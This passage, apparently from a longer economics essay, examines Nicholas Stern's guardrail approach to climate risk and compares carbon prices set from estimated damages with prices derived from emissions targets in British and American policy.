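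By November 2025 Stern was treating weak action as an option to rule out rather than one to weigh by its cost. In *The Growth Story of the 21st Century*, a set of slides about his latest book, he writes that "we are now going beyond comparing the cost of inaction with that of action", because inaction would be catastrophic (Stern, 2025). He still compares the two, however, maintaining that action costs far less than inaction.

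### What the rule requires

The guardrail approach has two steps. A government excludes every path that carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, then chooses among the remaining paths in the usual way. In symbols, a path a is permitted if

P(C | a) ≤ ε

where C is a catastrophe and ε is the highest chance of it that society will accept. From the permitted paths, the government takes the one with the highest welfare or the lowest cost. Where scientists disagree about P, a cautious government could require a path to pass on every credible estimate. Stern and colleagues state the rule in words and give no value for ε. In international agreements it takes the form of a temperature limit, such as 2°C.

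The guardrail rule has been called "lexicographic", after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before their second. The term is slightly misleading, because a strictly lexicographic rule would always select the path with the lowest chance of catastrophe, whatever its cost, and would use cost only to break ties. The guardrail approach instead treats all permitted paths as safe enough.

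Costs also affect the decision earlier than the definition suggests. Stern and colleagues say that society should choose the limit "taking account of the costs" of keeping to it, and should ask whether it is feasible. They acknowledge that a model with the limit built in can find the best way to stay within it but cannot help choose it. How strict the limit should be, which Stern and Nordhaus disagree about, remains a matter of judgement.

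### Working through the 2008 figures

The odds and costs in Stern's 2008 lecture show how far the rule can guide the choice of climate policy, though both the science and the technology have changed since he gave those figures.

| Stock held at (ppm CO2e) | Chance of exceeding 5°C | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 750 (roughly business as usual) | 47% | None |
| 650 | 24% | Not stated |
| 550 | 7% | About 1% of world GDP |
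| 500 | 3% | Not stated |
| 450 | 1% | About 3–4% of world GDP |

Moving from 750 to 550 ppm lowers the chance of exceeding 5°C by 40 percentage points and costs about 1 percent of GDP. Moving from 550 to 450 ppm lowers it by another 6 points and costs a further 2 to 3 percent of GDP. Each percentage point of risk removed in the second step therefore costs 13 to 20 times as much as in the first.

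Suppose a government regards warming of more than 5°C as equivalent to losing a fixed share of GDP every year. Stabilising at 550 ppm instead of 750 reduces the chance of such warming by 40 percentage points and costs 1 percent of GDP, so it is worthwhile if that share is above 2.5 percent. Even the standard DICE damage function, which Stern considers far too mild, gives a loss of about 6.6 percent at 5°C. Stabilising at 450 ppm instead of 550 is worthwhile only if the share is above 33 to 50 percent, and people who take 5°C of warming very seriously could disagree about whether it is that high.

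This calculation omits discounting, which makes strict targets look better because their costs come long before their benefits. It also omits the benefit of avoiding warming of 3 or 4°C, which makes them look worse. If catastrophe begins at 4°C, tightening the target from 550 to 450 cuts the risk by 21 percentage points, from 24 to 3 percent, and the break-even loss falls to between 10 and 14 percent of GDP.

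Under the guardrail approach, the limit on greenhouse gas concentrations still depends on how much risk society accepts. If it accepts a 10 percent chance of warming exceeding 5°C, 550 ppm is permitted but 650 is not. At 5 percent the limit has to be 500, and at 2 percent it has to be 450. Stern called 550 the upper limit of what anyone should contemplate, though he also called it "rather dangerous" and thought concentrations should ideally stay below 500. He never explained why the 7 percent chance of exceeding 5°C at 550 ppm was just about tolerable. He pointed out how little it would cost to avoid higher concentrations, so he seems to have chosen the limit by the kind of trade-off between cost and risk that the rule was supposed to replace.

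In Stern's defence, the main dispute in 2008 was about higher levels. Some economists, including Nordhaus and Mendelsohn, favoured stabilising at around 650 ppm or above. A government could reject 650 ppm without knowing whether the right limit was 550 or 450, and Stern's figures were good enough to support that decision.

With the IPCC's newer range for climate sensitivity, the chances of exceeding 5°C at 750, 650, 550 and 450 ppm fall to very roughly 30, 15, 5 and less than 1 percent. A target of 550 ppm is still preferable to 750 if warming of 5°C would cause a loss of at least about 4 percent of GDP. Preferring 450 to 550 requires a loss of around half of GDP or more, so the case for the stricter target is now weaker on these grounds. That choice is also largely of little practical relevance, because the stock of greenhouse gases has already passed 450 ppm.

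Stern would now put the danger at a lower temperature, since his 2025 slides describe tipping points as "possible and likely around 1.5°C to 2°C". If catastrophe begins at 2°C, none of the concentrations in his 2008 lecture would be acceptable, because even 450 ppm carried a 78 percent chance of exceeding 2°C.

### How it differs from similar rules

People often describe Stern's position as insurance, precaution or a strong dislike of risk. These are different rules, and on the 2008 figures they can lead to different choices. The comparison below is limited to three paths, at 750, 550 and 450 ppm, with the cost of reaching 450 ppm set at 3.5 percent of GDP.

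| Rule | Path chosen |
|---|---|
| Lowest expected loss, if exceeding 5°C costs 20% of GDP | 550 |
| Lowest expected loss, if exceeding 5°C costs 60% of GDP | 450 |
| Guardrail, accepting up to a 10% chance | 550 |
| Guardrail, accepting up to a 2% chance | 450 |
| Lowest chance of catastrophe, whatever the cost | 450 |
| Maximin, if exceeding 5°C is equally bad on every path | 750 |

A highly risk-averse person who maximises expected utility gives disasters more weight and may well choose 450. But if the cost of reaching 450 doubled to 7 percent, an optimiser who valued the disaster at 60 percent of GDP would switch to 550, while a government with a 2 percent guardrail would stay at 450 until someone changed the limit.

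Optimisation can also justify strict warming targets, without a guardrail. Bauer et al. (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, include climate risk in an optimisation and find that the risk of high damages in the distant future justifies large emissions cuts soon. Their results support strict targets under a variety of assumptions. Anyone who trusts such a calculation can reach much the same policy as Stern without giving up expected utility.

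*Climate Change Mitigation as Catastrophic Risk Management* (Dietz 2014) describes emissions cuts as a kind of planetary insurance. The comparison is loose because fire insurance pays the owner after a fire without changing the chance of one, whereas emissions cuts lower the chance of disaster but provide no payout if it happens anyway. In that respect they are more like a sprinkler system. Buying either insurance or sprinklers involves weighing the price against the risk, which is a trade-off rather than a guardrail. Emissions cuts do resemble insurance in bringing the largest benefits when warming turns out worse than expected and people are poorer. Stern and colleagues argue that economists should discount those benefits at a lower rate for this reason.

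Maximin means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Every path in the 2008 figures leaves some chance of exceeding 5°C. If that outcome is equally bad on every path, the worst result of a strict policy is the same disaster plus the cost of trying to prevent it, so maximin favours doing nothing. It favours strict limits only if they make the worst outcome milder. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a more useful version, in which the decision-maker considers several probability distributions and judges each policy by its expected utility under the least favourable one. Stern and colleagues cite this work in support of caution, but their own rule only requires the chance of catastrophe to be low enough.

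The precautionary principle comes in several forms. Governments adopted a mild one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This removes an excuse for delay but doesn't specify which policy to choose. Stricter forms require proof that an activity is safe, which could block new energy technologies as easily as coal. Under the guardrail approach, a government acts to prevent a catastrophe only if there is convincing evidence that the catastrophe is reasonably likely and can be avoided at moderate cost.

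In cost-effectiveness analysis, an economist takes a goal as given and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. Governments often use it in defence and safety regulation, where benefits are hard to value. In the guardrail approach, it is the second step, after a first step that is supposed to justify the goal. That justification depends on four premises.

### The choice is too large for marginal methods

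Analysts usually value a small loss by multiplying it by the well-being one more pound would bring. This method understates the harm from large losses. With η at 2, it is almost exact for a loss of 1 percent of consumption, but a loss of half does twice as much harm as the method implies, and a loss of nine-tenths does ten times as much. Marginal tests can also miss the best path. If damages jump at a tipping point, each side of it may have a path where cutting another tonne of emissions costs exactly what it saves. Comparing the cost and benefit of the last tonne cannot show which of the two paths is better.

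The changes at stake are large, which rules out deciding by marginal tests but not optimisation in general. Modellers who use DICE or PAGE calculate well-being along whole paths, so they can handle large changes, and the "first principles" that Stern appealed to in 2008 recommend the same calculation. To reject expected utility as well, Stern must also appeal to deep uncertainty.

### Nobody can rank some of the paths

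The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which Dietz describes, shows that people treat the two differently. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black. No single estimate of the second urn's contents can explain both choices, because the first implies that the second urn holds fewer than 50 red balls and the other implies that it holds fewer than 50 black ones. Many participants kept to their choices even after Ellsberg pointed this out.

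Leonard Savage, who developed the standard theory of decisions based on personal probabilities, thought it suited "small world" problems. Stern and colleagues argue that climate change is nothing like one. They compare forecasting its effects to forecasting before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had introduced new products but economists had data only from an economy without them.

Policies can't always be ranked when credible models disagree about how much they reduce risk. Suppose a strict policy costs 3 percent of GDP and the disaster it might prevent would cost 30 percent. In one credible model, the policy lowers the chance of disaster by 30 percentage points, which is worth 9 percent of GDP. In another, it lowers the chance by 5 points, which is worth 1.5 percent. If nobody can say how much weight each model deserves, neither adopting the policy nor rejecting it ranks above the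 other. Economists call a ranking with such gaps an incomplete ordering.

A sceptic can reply that governments have to choose anyway and that a guardrail needs probabilities too, since nobody can call a risk unacceptably high while claiming to have no idea how high it is. This is a serious problem for the way Stern and colleagues put their case. A partial answer is that it takes less information to tell whether a risk is above or below a limit than to calculate an average. If credible estimates run from 25 to 50 percent for one path and from 1 to 8 percent for another, a 10 percent limit separates them, but a 5 percent limit does not settle whether the second path is acceptable. Deep uncertainty therefore favours the guardrail approach when paths differ greatly in risk, but gives it little advantage when their risks are close.

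Other economists keep the optimisation and add an aversion to unknown probabilities. According to Dietz, one paper attributes more than half of what society should be willing to pay for emissions cuts to this aversion, though he advises taking the figures "with many pinches of salt". He also says economists disagree about which model should replace the standard one, and that some would keep it. Those who would keep it have a point, because Ellsberg's experiment shows how people choose, which doesn't settle how a government should choose.

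### Some risks are intolerable

Stern and colleagues base this premise partly on who bears the risk, citing the old legal doctrine that the state holds natural resources in trust for later generations. A trustee who risked the beneficiaries' lives to save a modest sum would be at fault even if the beneficiaries were likely to end up rich. This argument does not depend on η or δ. Stern and colleagues also cite the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which more than 190 countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C without first agreeing on probabilities, discounting or the value of a lost life.

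People tolerate some risk of catastrophe, including the risk from asteroids. Stern can fairly answer that a 24 percent chance of more than 5°C of warming is far higher than the chance of a large asteroid strike. That answer doesn't help in choosing between a 7 percent chance and a 1 percent chance, and no evidence shows where between them the risk becomes intolerable.

A sharp limit also produces odd results. With ε at 10 percent, a government would have to reject a path with a 10.1 percent chance of catastrophe in favour of one with a 9.9 percent chance, even if the second cost far more. If it always chose the cheapest permitted path, it would also accept a 9 percent chance of catastrophe rather than pay a trivial amount more to reduce it to 1 percent. It could avoid this by maximising expected utility among the permitted paths, but those paths still carry some chance of catastrophe, so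 it would still need the disputed calculation. Stern and colleagues say that the faults of standard models matter less once a limit excludes the worst outcomes. That is plausible when the remaining risk is tiny, but not when it is 7 percent.

The Paris Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments agreed that warming above 2°C was unacceptable, but they did not agree to pay what it would take to avoid it, and their current pledges would not keep warming below 2°C even if carried out in full. Stern and colleagues blame opposition from interests that expect to lose. That is surely part of the explanation, but voters' unwillingness to pay may be another.

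### Avoiding them costs a moderate amount

Stern's 2008 estimate of 1 percent of GDP for 550 ppm was on the low side. Dietz reports that by 2014 the IPCC's median estimate was closer to 2 percent. John Weyant, an energy modeller at Stanford, had argued that the cost might be as high as 10 percent. Dietz and Stern rejected that figure partly because they thought it would require an average cost of $1,000 per tonne of emissions cut, but their arithmetic is wrong. They calculate that an average of $100 a tonne would come to 3.6 percent of GDP in 2050, so 10 percent corresponds to about $280, which is still expensive but much less absurd. Their better argument is that the highest estimates came from models with unrealistic assumptions about technology.

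Falling technology costs have since helped Stern's case. In his 2025 slides he says that nobody working on the Review anticipated the 80 percent fall in the cost of solar electricity over the following decade, and that clean technologies are now cheaper than dirty ones in sectors responsible for a third of emissions. Stern and Stiglitz argue in *Climate change and growth* that stronger action may increase growth even by economists' conventional measures. If so, governments don't need a guardrail to justify it, because a policy that makes people richer and safer passes any cost-benefit test. The guardrail matters for emissions cuts that still cost more than they save, as many do in steel, cement and aviation.

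Cost also depends on how strict the limit is and how late governments start. In 2008 Stern estimated that after a 30-year delay the greenhouse gas stock would be about 530 ppm, and that holding it at 550 ppm would then cost as much as holding it at 450 ppm would have cost without the delay. Nordhaus wrote in 2018 that keeping to 1.5°C was "essentially infeasible" in DICE. He believes costs rise steeply as limits get tighter, while Stern and colleagues believe risks rise steeply beyond 2°C. Both could be right, in which case there might be no path that is both safe and only moderately expensive, and a government following the guardrail approach would have no acceptable option.

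### The drink-driving limit

Stern and colleagues compare their approach to the legal blood alcohol limit for drivers. They also mention safety lines on railway platforms and limits on harmful substances in food. Drink-driving is a good test because governments have used such limits for decades.

The legal alcohol limit for drivers shows why a sharp line can be useful even where the danger increases gradually. A driver's chance of crashing rises with every drink and doesn't jump at any particular level. Parliament could have asked each driver to weigh the risk against the convenience of driving home, but drivers who have been drinking judge this badly, and the police could not have enforced it. A single number is easy to understand and check. Similarly, a temperature limit gives nearly 200 governments something to measure their plans against.

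Each government set its legal alcohol limit for drivers by judging how much inconvenience to accept for greater safety. Britain chose 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood in 1967, Scotland reduced its limit to 50 in 2014, and Sweden's is 20. Governments could also learn from the results. Houra Haghpanahan and colleagues reported in the *Lancet* in 2019 that Scotland's stricter limit had not reduced road accidents compared with England and Wales. With millions of journeys to study, the probabilities are well known, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis works here. The example therefore supports using thresholds for enforcement much more than using them under deep uncertainty.

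Drivers also control how much they drink, whereas no government controls the temperature. Stern made this point in 2008, when he preferred a limit on the stock of gases because temperature depends partly on chance and policy cannot target it directly. And a driver who is over the limit can stay out of the car for the few hours it takes to sober up, but people have to live on the planet while it cools.

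### The 1.5°C limit

In Paris, governments also agreed to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. After the IPCC reported in 2018 that 2°C was considerably more dangerous than 1.5°C, many governments treated 1.5°C as the main target, and it dominated the Glasgow climate conference in 2021. Stern and colleagues present this as an example of the guardrail approach working well, because governments tightened the limit in response to evidence about risk.

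Warming has nearly reached the 1.5°C limit. Stern put it at 1.4°C in his slides of November 2025. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than pre-industrial times, making it the first calendar year above 1.5°C. Scientists usually apply the limit to an average over about two decades, however, and the UN Environment Programme expects that average to pass 1.5°C within the next ten years. The limit still has legal force. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice described 1.5°C as the primary temperature goal that countries agreed under the Paris Agreement.

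Read literally, the guardrail approach excludes every path that exceeds 1.5°C. If every available path does, the approach gives a government no guidance. It cannot rank 1.6°C above 3°C, although anyone worried about catastrophe would greatly prefer 1.6°C.

Governments could respond to passing 1.5°C by adopting a limit of 1.7°C and later, if necessary, 1.8°C, since the Paris Agreement also contains the words "well below 2°C". This is sensible, but a limit that moves whenever somebody reaches it soon stops constraining anyone. A long enough series of closely spaced limits also amounts to saying that each tenth of a degree matters. Stern writes in his slides that risks escalate "with every fraction of degree of warming", which is a good reason to keep cutting emissions after passing 1.5°C, but it describes risk that rises continuously rather than jumping at a particular temperature.

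Another response is to treat the limit as a temperature to return to after exceeding it. Warming rises by roughly 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, so lowering the temperature by 0.1°C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes, or around five years of current emissions. Cooling would not bring back melted ice sheets or extinct species. A government trying to minimise harm would have to consider how far and for how long temperatures overshoot the limit, and what it would cost to shorten the overshoot.

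Economists who study climate targets found a related problem well before warming came this close to the limit. A target usually comes with a required probability of success, such as a 65 percent chance of staying below 2°C. Neubersch, Held and Otto (2014), in *Operationalizing climate targets under learning*, point out that new information can then appear harmful, or can leave a government with no policy that meets the requirement.

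Suppose there is a 65 percent chance that the climate responds mildly to emissions, in which case a policy costing 1 percent of GDP keeps warming below 2°C. If the climate responds strongly, meeting that target takes a policy costing 10 percent. Before anyone knows which is true, the rule allows the cheaper policy, which has a 65 percent chance of meeting the target. If scientists find out first, the government spends 1 percent in the mild case and 10 percent in the strong one, so the expected cost rises to 4.15 percent. A government that cared only about meeting the rule at the lowest cost would therefore pay to avoid finding out. And if the response is so strong that no policy can keep warming below 2°C, finding out leaves the government with no option that the rule allows.

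Neubersch and colleagues recommend cost-risk analysis instead. The government replaces the fixed limit with a penalty for exceeding it, and maximises

W − βR

W is welfare after the cost of cutting emissions, R is the expected amount by which warming exceeds the limit, and β is the weight on that risk. The analyst typically chooses β so that, without new information, the calculation reproduces the official target at its stated level of safety. Exceeding the limit by 0.1°C then counts far less than exceeding it by 1°C, so a government still has a reason to cut emissions after warming passes the limit, and learning more about the climate no longer appears harmful.

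This is a trade-off, so it does not exclude any paths before considering their cost. But it keeps the most useful feature of Stern's approach: nobody has to estimate the damage from 4 or 5°C of warming, because the weight on risk comes from the target governments agreed on.

In a recent extension described in the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), Vito Avakumović and Benjamin Blanz included estimated losses in farming, labour productivity and health in the welfare calculation and kept a penalty for damage that economists cannot estimate. The estimated losses accounted for 58 percent of the risk implied by a 2°C target with a 65 percent level of safety. In their updated model, cost-risk analysis and a fixed target led to nearly the same policy, so switching to a penalty need not weaken a target that governments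 can still meet.

The other 42 percent is the additional harm governments must expect if 2°C is the right target. It is not a measurement of catastrophic risk, because governments may have chosen a target that is too strict or too lax. Even so, it narrows the argument between Stern and the modellers. Someone who accepts the three estimated losses but rejects the 2°C target has to explain why ice sheets, migration, war and everything else Avakumović and Blanz left out together deserve less weight than that.

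## Setting a carbon price from damages or from a target

Officials routinely decide whether a road, a boiler regulation or a wind farm is worth its cost, and to do so they need a value for each tonne of carbon dioxide it adds or saves. Economists who favour optimisation use the social cost of carbon (SCC), the harm done by one more tonne. Those who start from a temperature limit use the marginal abatement cost (MAC), the cost of the last cut needed to stay within that limit. The two would be equal on an optimal emissions path, but in practice one can be several times the other, and officials then approve different projects depending on which they use.

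### How to calculate each price

To find the SCC, an analyst runs an integrated assessment model twice, once on a chosen emissions path and once with an extra tonne emitted in, say, 2030. The difference between the runs is the consumption people lose in each later year. The analyst discounts those losses, adds them up and averages the total over many runs with different assumptions. If the extra tonne costs people £1 a year for a century, the SCC is about £54 at the Review's discount rate of 1.4 percent, £32 at 3 percent and £14 at 7 percent.

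A price based on a target starts from a forecast of emissions. Economists project emissions without further policies and subtract the target to find the gap. They then list the ways of cutting emissions from cheapest to most expensive, and work up the list until the cuts close the gap. The price is the lowest p for which

A(p) ≥ B − E

where B is projected emissions, E is the target, and A(p) is the amount that the country can cut at a cost of p or less per tonne.

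Suppose a country has to cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 50 million tonnes a year. Insulation could save 20 million tonnes at £10 a tonne, better boilers another 20 million at £35, and heat pumps 20 million more at £60. Insulation and boilers provide only 40 million, so the country needs some heat pumps and the carbon price is £60. If a recession then lowers projected emissions by 15 million tonnes, the country has to cut only 35 million and the price falls to £35, although a tonne of carbon dioxide does as much harm as before.

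### A project that passes one test and fails the other

Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change published both kinds of price in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009). It estimated the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at £34. For homes, transport and other sectors outside the European Union's emissions trading system, it estimated that cutting the last tonne needed to meet Britain's target would cost £60.

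Suppose an insulation programme would cut emissions by 100,000 tonnes in 2020 and cost £4.5 million after deducting fuel savings. At a carbon price of £34 a tonne, the cut is worth £3.4 million, so the programme makes a net loss of £1.1 million and officials reject it. At £60 a tonne, the cut is worth £6 million, and they approve it with a net benefit of £1.5 million.

The results can be reversed inside the trading system, where the target-based price was £25, the forecast price of an emissions allowance. A programme to make electric motors more efficient at a cost of £30 per tonne saved would pass at the damage-based price of £34 but fail at £25. The lower price makes sense because the cap is fixed. If British factories use less electricity, other firms can buy the spare allowances and total emissions stay the same, so Britain gains only the price of the allowances.

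The two methods also respond differently to news:

| What changes | Price from damages | Price from a target |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists find that warming does more harm | Rises | Stays the same until the government tightens the target |
| Clean technology becomes cheaper | Changes little | Falls |
| The government tightens its target | Falls in some models | Rises |

An extra tonne of carbon dioxide does more harm in a hotter world, so the SCC can fall when a target gets tighter. The Review put the SCC at about $85 per tonne of carbon dioxide under business as usual, but at only $25 to $30 on a path to 450–550 ppm CO2e. A government that adopted a stricter target and then used the SCC to choose projects would value each tonne less just when it needed to cut emissions more. DECC also points out that the method is circular, because officials need an emissions path to calculate the SCC but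 are supposed to use the SCC to choose the path.

### Stern's case for starting from a target

In his January 2008 lecture, Stern argued for setting the carbon price from a target. He called the SCC "a very weak foundation for policy" because it depends on ethics, technology and emissions centuries ahead, and he complained that people often quote a figure without saying which emissions path it assumes. He also worried that if the price were set too low, emissions would be higher than expected and much of the harm would be irreversible. A government that instead fixes the quantity of emissions risks paying more than it planned.

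That argument is stronger over decades than over a year or two. One year's emissions add only about half a percent to the stock of greenhouse gases, so a brief overshoot does little harm, while forcing firms to meet an exact limit every year can be very expensive. A government can hold the price steady for several years and raise it if emissions stay above the target. Stern similarly wanted fixed long-term targets and a price that governments revise as they learn.

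To find the price, Stern estimated that holding the greenhouse gas stock at 550 ppm CO2e would require emissions in 2030 to be about 20 billion tonnes below business as usual. On a cost curve from the consultancy McKinsey, cutting the last of those tonnes would cost around €30. He also wanted a price high enough to make carbon capture worthwhile at coal-fired power stations, because he expected China and India to rely mainly on coal for decades.

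Stern still wanted governments to compare the social cost of carbon (SCC) with the marginal abatement cost (MAC) and reconsider their policy if the two were far apart. In 2008 both were about $30, using the Review's SCC for a 550 ppm path, so his preference for targets made no difference to the price at first. It began to affect the price when governments adopted stricter limits, which raised the MAC.

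### The 2017 Commission and the American proposal

At the UN climate conference in Marrakech in 2016, a coalition of governments and companies that supports carbon pricing asked Stern and Stiglitz to lead a High-Level Commission on Carbon Prices. The commission was to find the prices that would deliver the Paris Agreement, taking the temperature goal as given.

*A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (Stern, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2022) describes the three kinds of evidence that the Commission used. Studies of particular technologies give "switching prices", the carbon prices at which a clean option becomes as cheap as a dirty one. For example, if electricity from gas costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than electricity from coal and emits half a tonne less carbon dioxide, the switching price is $40 a tonne. National models estimate the carbon price at which a country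 would meet its goal, and global models do the same for the world.

The Commission recommended a price of at least $40–80 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2020 and $50–100 by 2030. No formula combines the three kinds of evidence, so the Commission's members set the range by judgement. They also assumed that governments would adopt other policies, such as efficiency standards and support for research. Without these policies, the carbon price would have to be higher.

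In January 2021, President Biden told officials to produce a new social cost of carbon (SCC) and began rejoining the Paris Agreement on the same day. Stern and Stiglitz warned of an "intellectual and policy collision" between the two decisions. The Obama administration's SCC for 2030 was about $60 in 2018 prices, and they thought meeting the Paris goals now required a price closer to $100. Officials using the lower figure would turn down projects that the country needed to meet its own goal.

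In 2022, Stern and Stiglitz proposed that the government set its carbon value from the cost of reaching net zero by 2050, and they now treated $100 as the minimum for 2030. If this was not legally possible, they suggested that officials could keep using an integrated assessment model but constrain it to paths that stay within the agreed temperature limit. At the very least, they wanted officials to calculate a target-based price and check the social cost of carbon (SCC) against it.

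The version with a temperature limit shows how the two prices are related. On the best path that respects a binding limit,

MAC = SCC + μ

where μ is what society would gain if it could emit one more tonne without breaking the limit. The limit can be justified only if the model leaves out harm worth at least μ per tonne. Britain's 2009 figures for 2050 were £200 a tonne from the target and £62 from damages, so μ was roughly £138. Anyone who thought the target worth its cost had to believe that the model missed more than two-thirds of the harm. That is possible, given how little the models say about catastrophe, but the cost of heat pumps and wind farms cannot show whether it is true.

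### The defence of the SCC

Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021), four American economists, replied to Stern and Stiglitz in *Science*. Their main complaint is that a target-based price "takes no account whatsoever of benefits". It can help a government reach a goal cheaply, but it would look just as authoritative if the goal were far too strict or far too lax. They object to Stern and Stiglitz calling such a price a "social cost of carbon". They are right about the label, because it describes the harm from emissions, not the cost of preventing that harm.

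Dieter Helm, an Oxford economist who reviewed the British change, had drawn the distinction twelve years earlier. Helm (2009), in *Peer Review*, accepts the target-based price for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but says the social cost of carbon still matters for judging whether the target is efficient. Stern took much the same view in 2008.

Stern and Stiglitz reply that governments already weighed benefits and costs when they agreed on the target. Kaufman, Barron and colleagues (2020) took a more modest position in *A Near-Term to Net Zero Alternative to the Social Cost of Carbon*, a year before the *Science* article. They ask policymakers to choose a pathway that "imperfectly balances" benefits and costs because, as Noah Kaufman told State of the Planet (2020), the risks are "far too complex for credible comprehensive damage estimates". This is a reasonable defence of choosing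 a target by judgement, but it doesn't answer the objection that nobody can check the judgement afterwards by looking at the price.

Aldy and colleagues also argue that politicians can change a target at will. The first Trump administration had no emissions target, so its target-based price would have been zero. They consider the SCC better protected because it depends on scientific estimates of damage. But the same administration cut the SCC for 2030 to $8, mainly by leaving out harm to other countries. Whether to count that harm is a political and moral choice that climate science cannot settle. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has argued that the government should at least report the benefits to Americans separately, because Americans bear the costs.

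The two sides disagree most directly about whether a price based on damages or one based on a target is more uncertain. British officials thought the uncertainty about abatement costs was "far lower" than the uncertainty about damages. Aldy and colleagues respond with IPCC figures in which the carbon price needed to limit warming to 1.5°C ranges from $135 to $5,500 a tonne. In many of the models behind that range, meeting the target depends on burning plant matter for electricity and burying the carbon dioxide on a huge scale, and nobody knows what that would cost.

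Kaufman and colleagues try to avoid this problem by calculating prices only for the next decade or so. A government picks a date for net zero, chooses a path to it, estimates the near-term prices that, together with its other policies, would keep the country on that path, and repeats the exercise as it learns more. For an American goal of net zero by 2050, Kaufman and colleagues estimate $34 to $64 a tonne in 2025 and $77 to $124 in 2030. The results depend most on oil prices and the other policies in place.

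The 2030 range is narrow enough to be useful, and economists know much more about the cost of heat pumps in 2030 than about the damage from warming in 2200. But the range comes from varying the assumptions in one energy model, so the real uncertainty is larger. Choosing the emissions path also takes a good deal of judgement. If a government puts off most of its cuts until the 2040s, the carbon price will be low now but may have to become impossibly high later.

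A carbon price set from a target can also mislead because it depends on other policies. If a government subsidises wind power heavily, it needs a lower carbon price to meet the same target, but taxpayers still pay for the subsidy. British officials assumed the country could buy emissions cuts from abroad after 2030, an assumption that Aldy and colleagues say substantially lowered the price. Buying those cuts would require a worldwide carbon market, which doesn't exist.

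American law is another obstacle. In 2008 a federal court ruled that fuel economy standards must account for the benefits of lower emissions, and presidents of both parties have required agencies to compare the benefits and costs of major rules. A price based only on costs may not meet these requirements. Stern and colleagues answer that the target itself reflects a comparison of benefits and costs, and they offer the model with a temperature limit in case the courts disagree.

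A target-based price has a further weakness in the United States that neither side emphasises. Its justification is that cutting a tonne of emissions in one place spares the country an expensive cut elsewhere. That holds if the government will meet the target, as a legal duty would encourage it to do. Biden's 2050 goal was a pledge that no statute required the country to meet. If the country was going to miss the goal anyway, cutting an extra tonne would not spare anyone a cut elsewhere, and its value would be the harm avoided, which the SCC measures.

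Aldy and colleagues say that a target-based price is inward-looking, whereas an SCC that counts global damage encourages countries to act for one another's benefit. DECC argued the reverse, saying that if each country calculated its own SCC, the figures would vary widely and some governments would use low ones as an excuse to do less. Either method works well among governments that want to cooperate, but the American figure of $8 shows that using an SCC doesn't make a government cooperate.

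### What Britain did

Britain's first carbon price after the Review came directly from Stern's modelling. Three economists at Defra, the environment department, recommended a value based on the social cost of carbon for the range of greenhouse gas concentrations the Review proposed (Price, Thornton and Nelson, 2007). The government used the figure for 550 ppm CO2e, which was £25.50 a tonne in 2007, rising by 2 percent a year.

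The British government stopped basing its carbon price on the social cost of carbon (SCC) in July 2009. The Department of Energy and Climate Change explained that published estimates of the SCC ran from zero to over £1,000 per tonne of carbon, that the models left out effects such as mass migration, and that damage could jump at a tipping point. Britain also now had legally binding targets. It would miss or overshoot them if it used a price that didn't match them, and missing the European ones could lead to costly legal proceedings.

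DECC kept the damage models only to help choose the targets, and even there they were not decisive. The Committee on Climate Change, the government's statutory adviser, recommended keeping the central estimate of warming in 2100 close to 2°C and the chance of 4°C, a potentially catastrophic temperature, below 1 percent. It worked back from those limits to an 80 percent cut in British emissions by 2050, which became law.

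DECC's central price for 2030 was £70 a tonne, with a range of £35 to £105. In September 2021, after Parliament had replaced the 80 percent target with net zero, officials raised the central price for 2030 to £280 (in 2020 prices), with a range of £140 to £420, and applied one set of prices to all sectors. Allowing for inflation, the central price had roughly tripled. The bottom of the new range was above the top of the old one because the old range covered uncertainty about the cost of meeting a target but not the chance that the target would change.

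### Did Stern cause the British change?

The timing suggests that Stern's January 2008 lecture did not prompt the switch to a target-based price. When Defra published the damage-based price in December 2007, it had already told the experts who reviewed that price that it would consider replacing it with one based on marginal abatement costs "in the coming year". DECC's 2009 paper also lists the Stern Review in its bibliography but not the lecture.

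Several of those reviewers had themselves suggested the change, according to DECC's *Response of Government Economists to Peer Reviewers Comments* (2009). Others were making the case independently of Stern. Watkiss and Downing argue in *Social cost of carbon* that once the government has set a long-term goal, officials should use prices consistent with it. Paul Watkiss repeated the point in his review of the new method for DECC, *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation* (2009), where he observes that Britain had not used the SCC to set its targets, so a price based on it was likely to miss them. None of the reviewers opposed the change.

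One link to Stern's circle is Simon Dietz, who had worked on the Review and commented on the 2007 price. *Review comments*, a document on his page at the London School of Economics, says that consistency with the government's overall policy on emissions matters most in everyday appraisal. That is close to the argument DECC adopted, but Dietz was one of several people who commented.

DECC noted in 2009 that Stern now thought inaction could cost significantly more than the Review had estimated. It treated this as a reason to update the PAGE model, but did not cite it in support of the new pricing method. Stern may have influenced officials in private, since he had worked in government until 2007, but no published document shows this.

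The claim that Stern influenced the change indirectly is easier to defend. The Review helped build support for the Climate Change Act of 2008, which set the binding targets that made Britain's old carbon price unworkable. On this account, his influence came mainly through the Review, before he argued against the social cost of carbon.

### What the United States did

American agencies began using the SCC after the court ruling of 2008, and the figure has depended heavily on who was president. These are the central values for a tonne emitted in 2030, in dollars of slightly different years:

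| Administration | Value for 2030 | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | About $60 | Global damage, 3% discount rate |
| Trump, first term | $8 | Damage to the United States only |
| Biden, 2021 | $62 | Global damage, 3% discount rate |
| Biden, 2023 | $230 | Global damage, 2% discount rate, new damage estimates |
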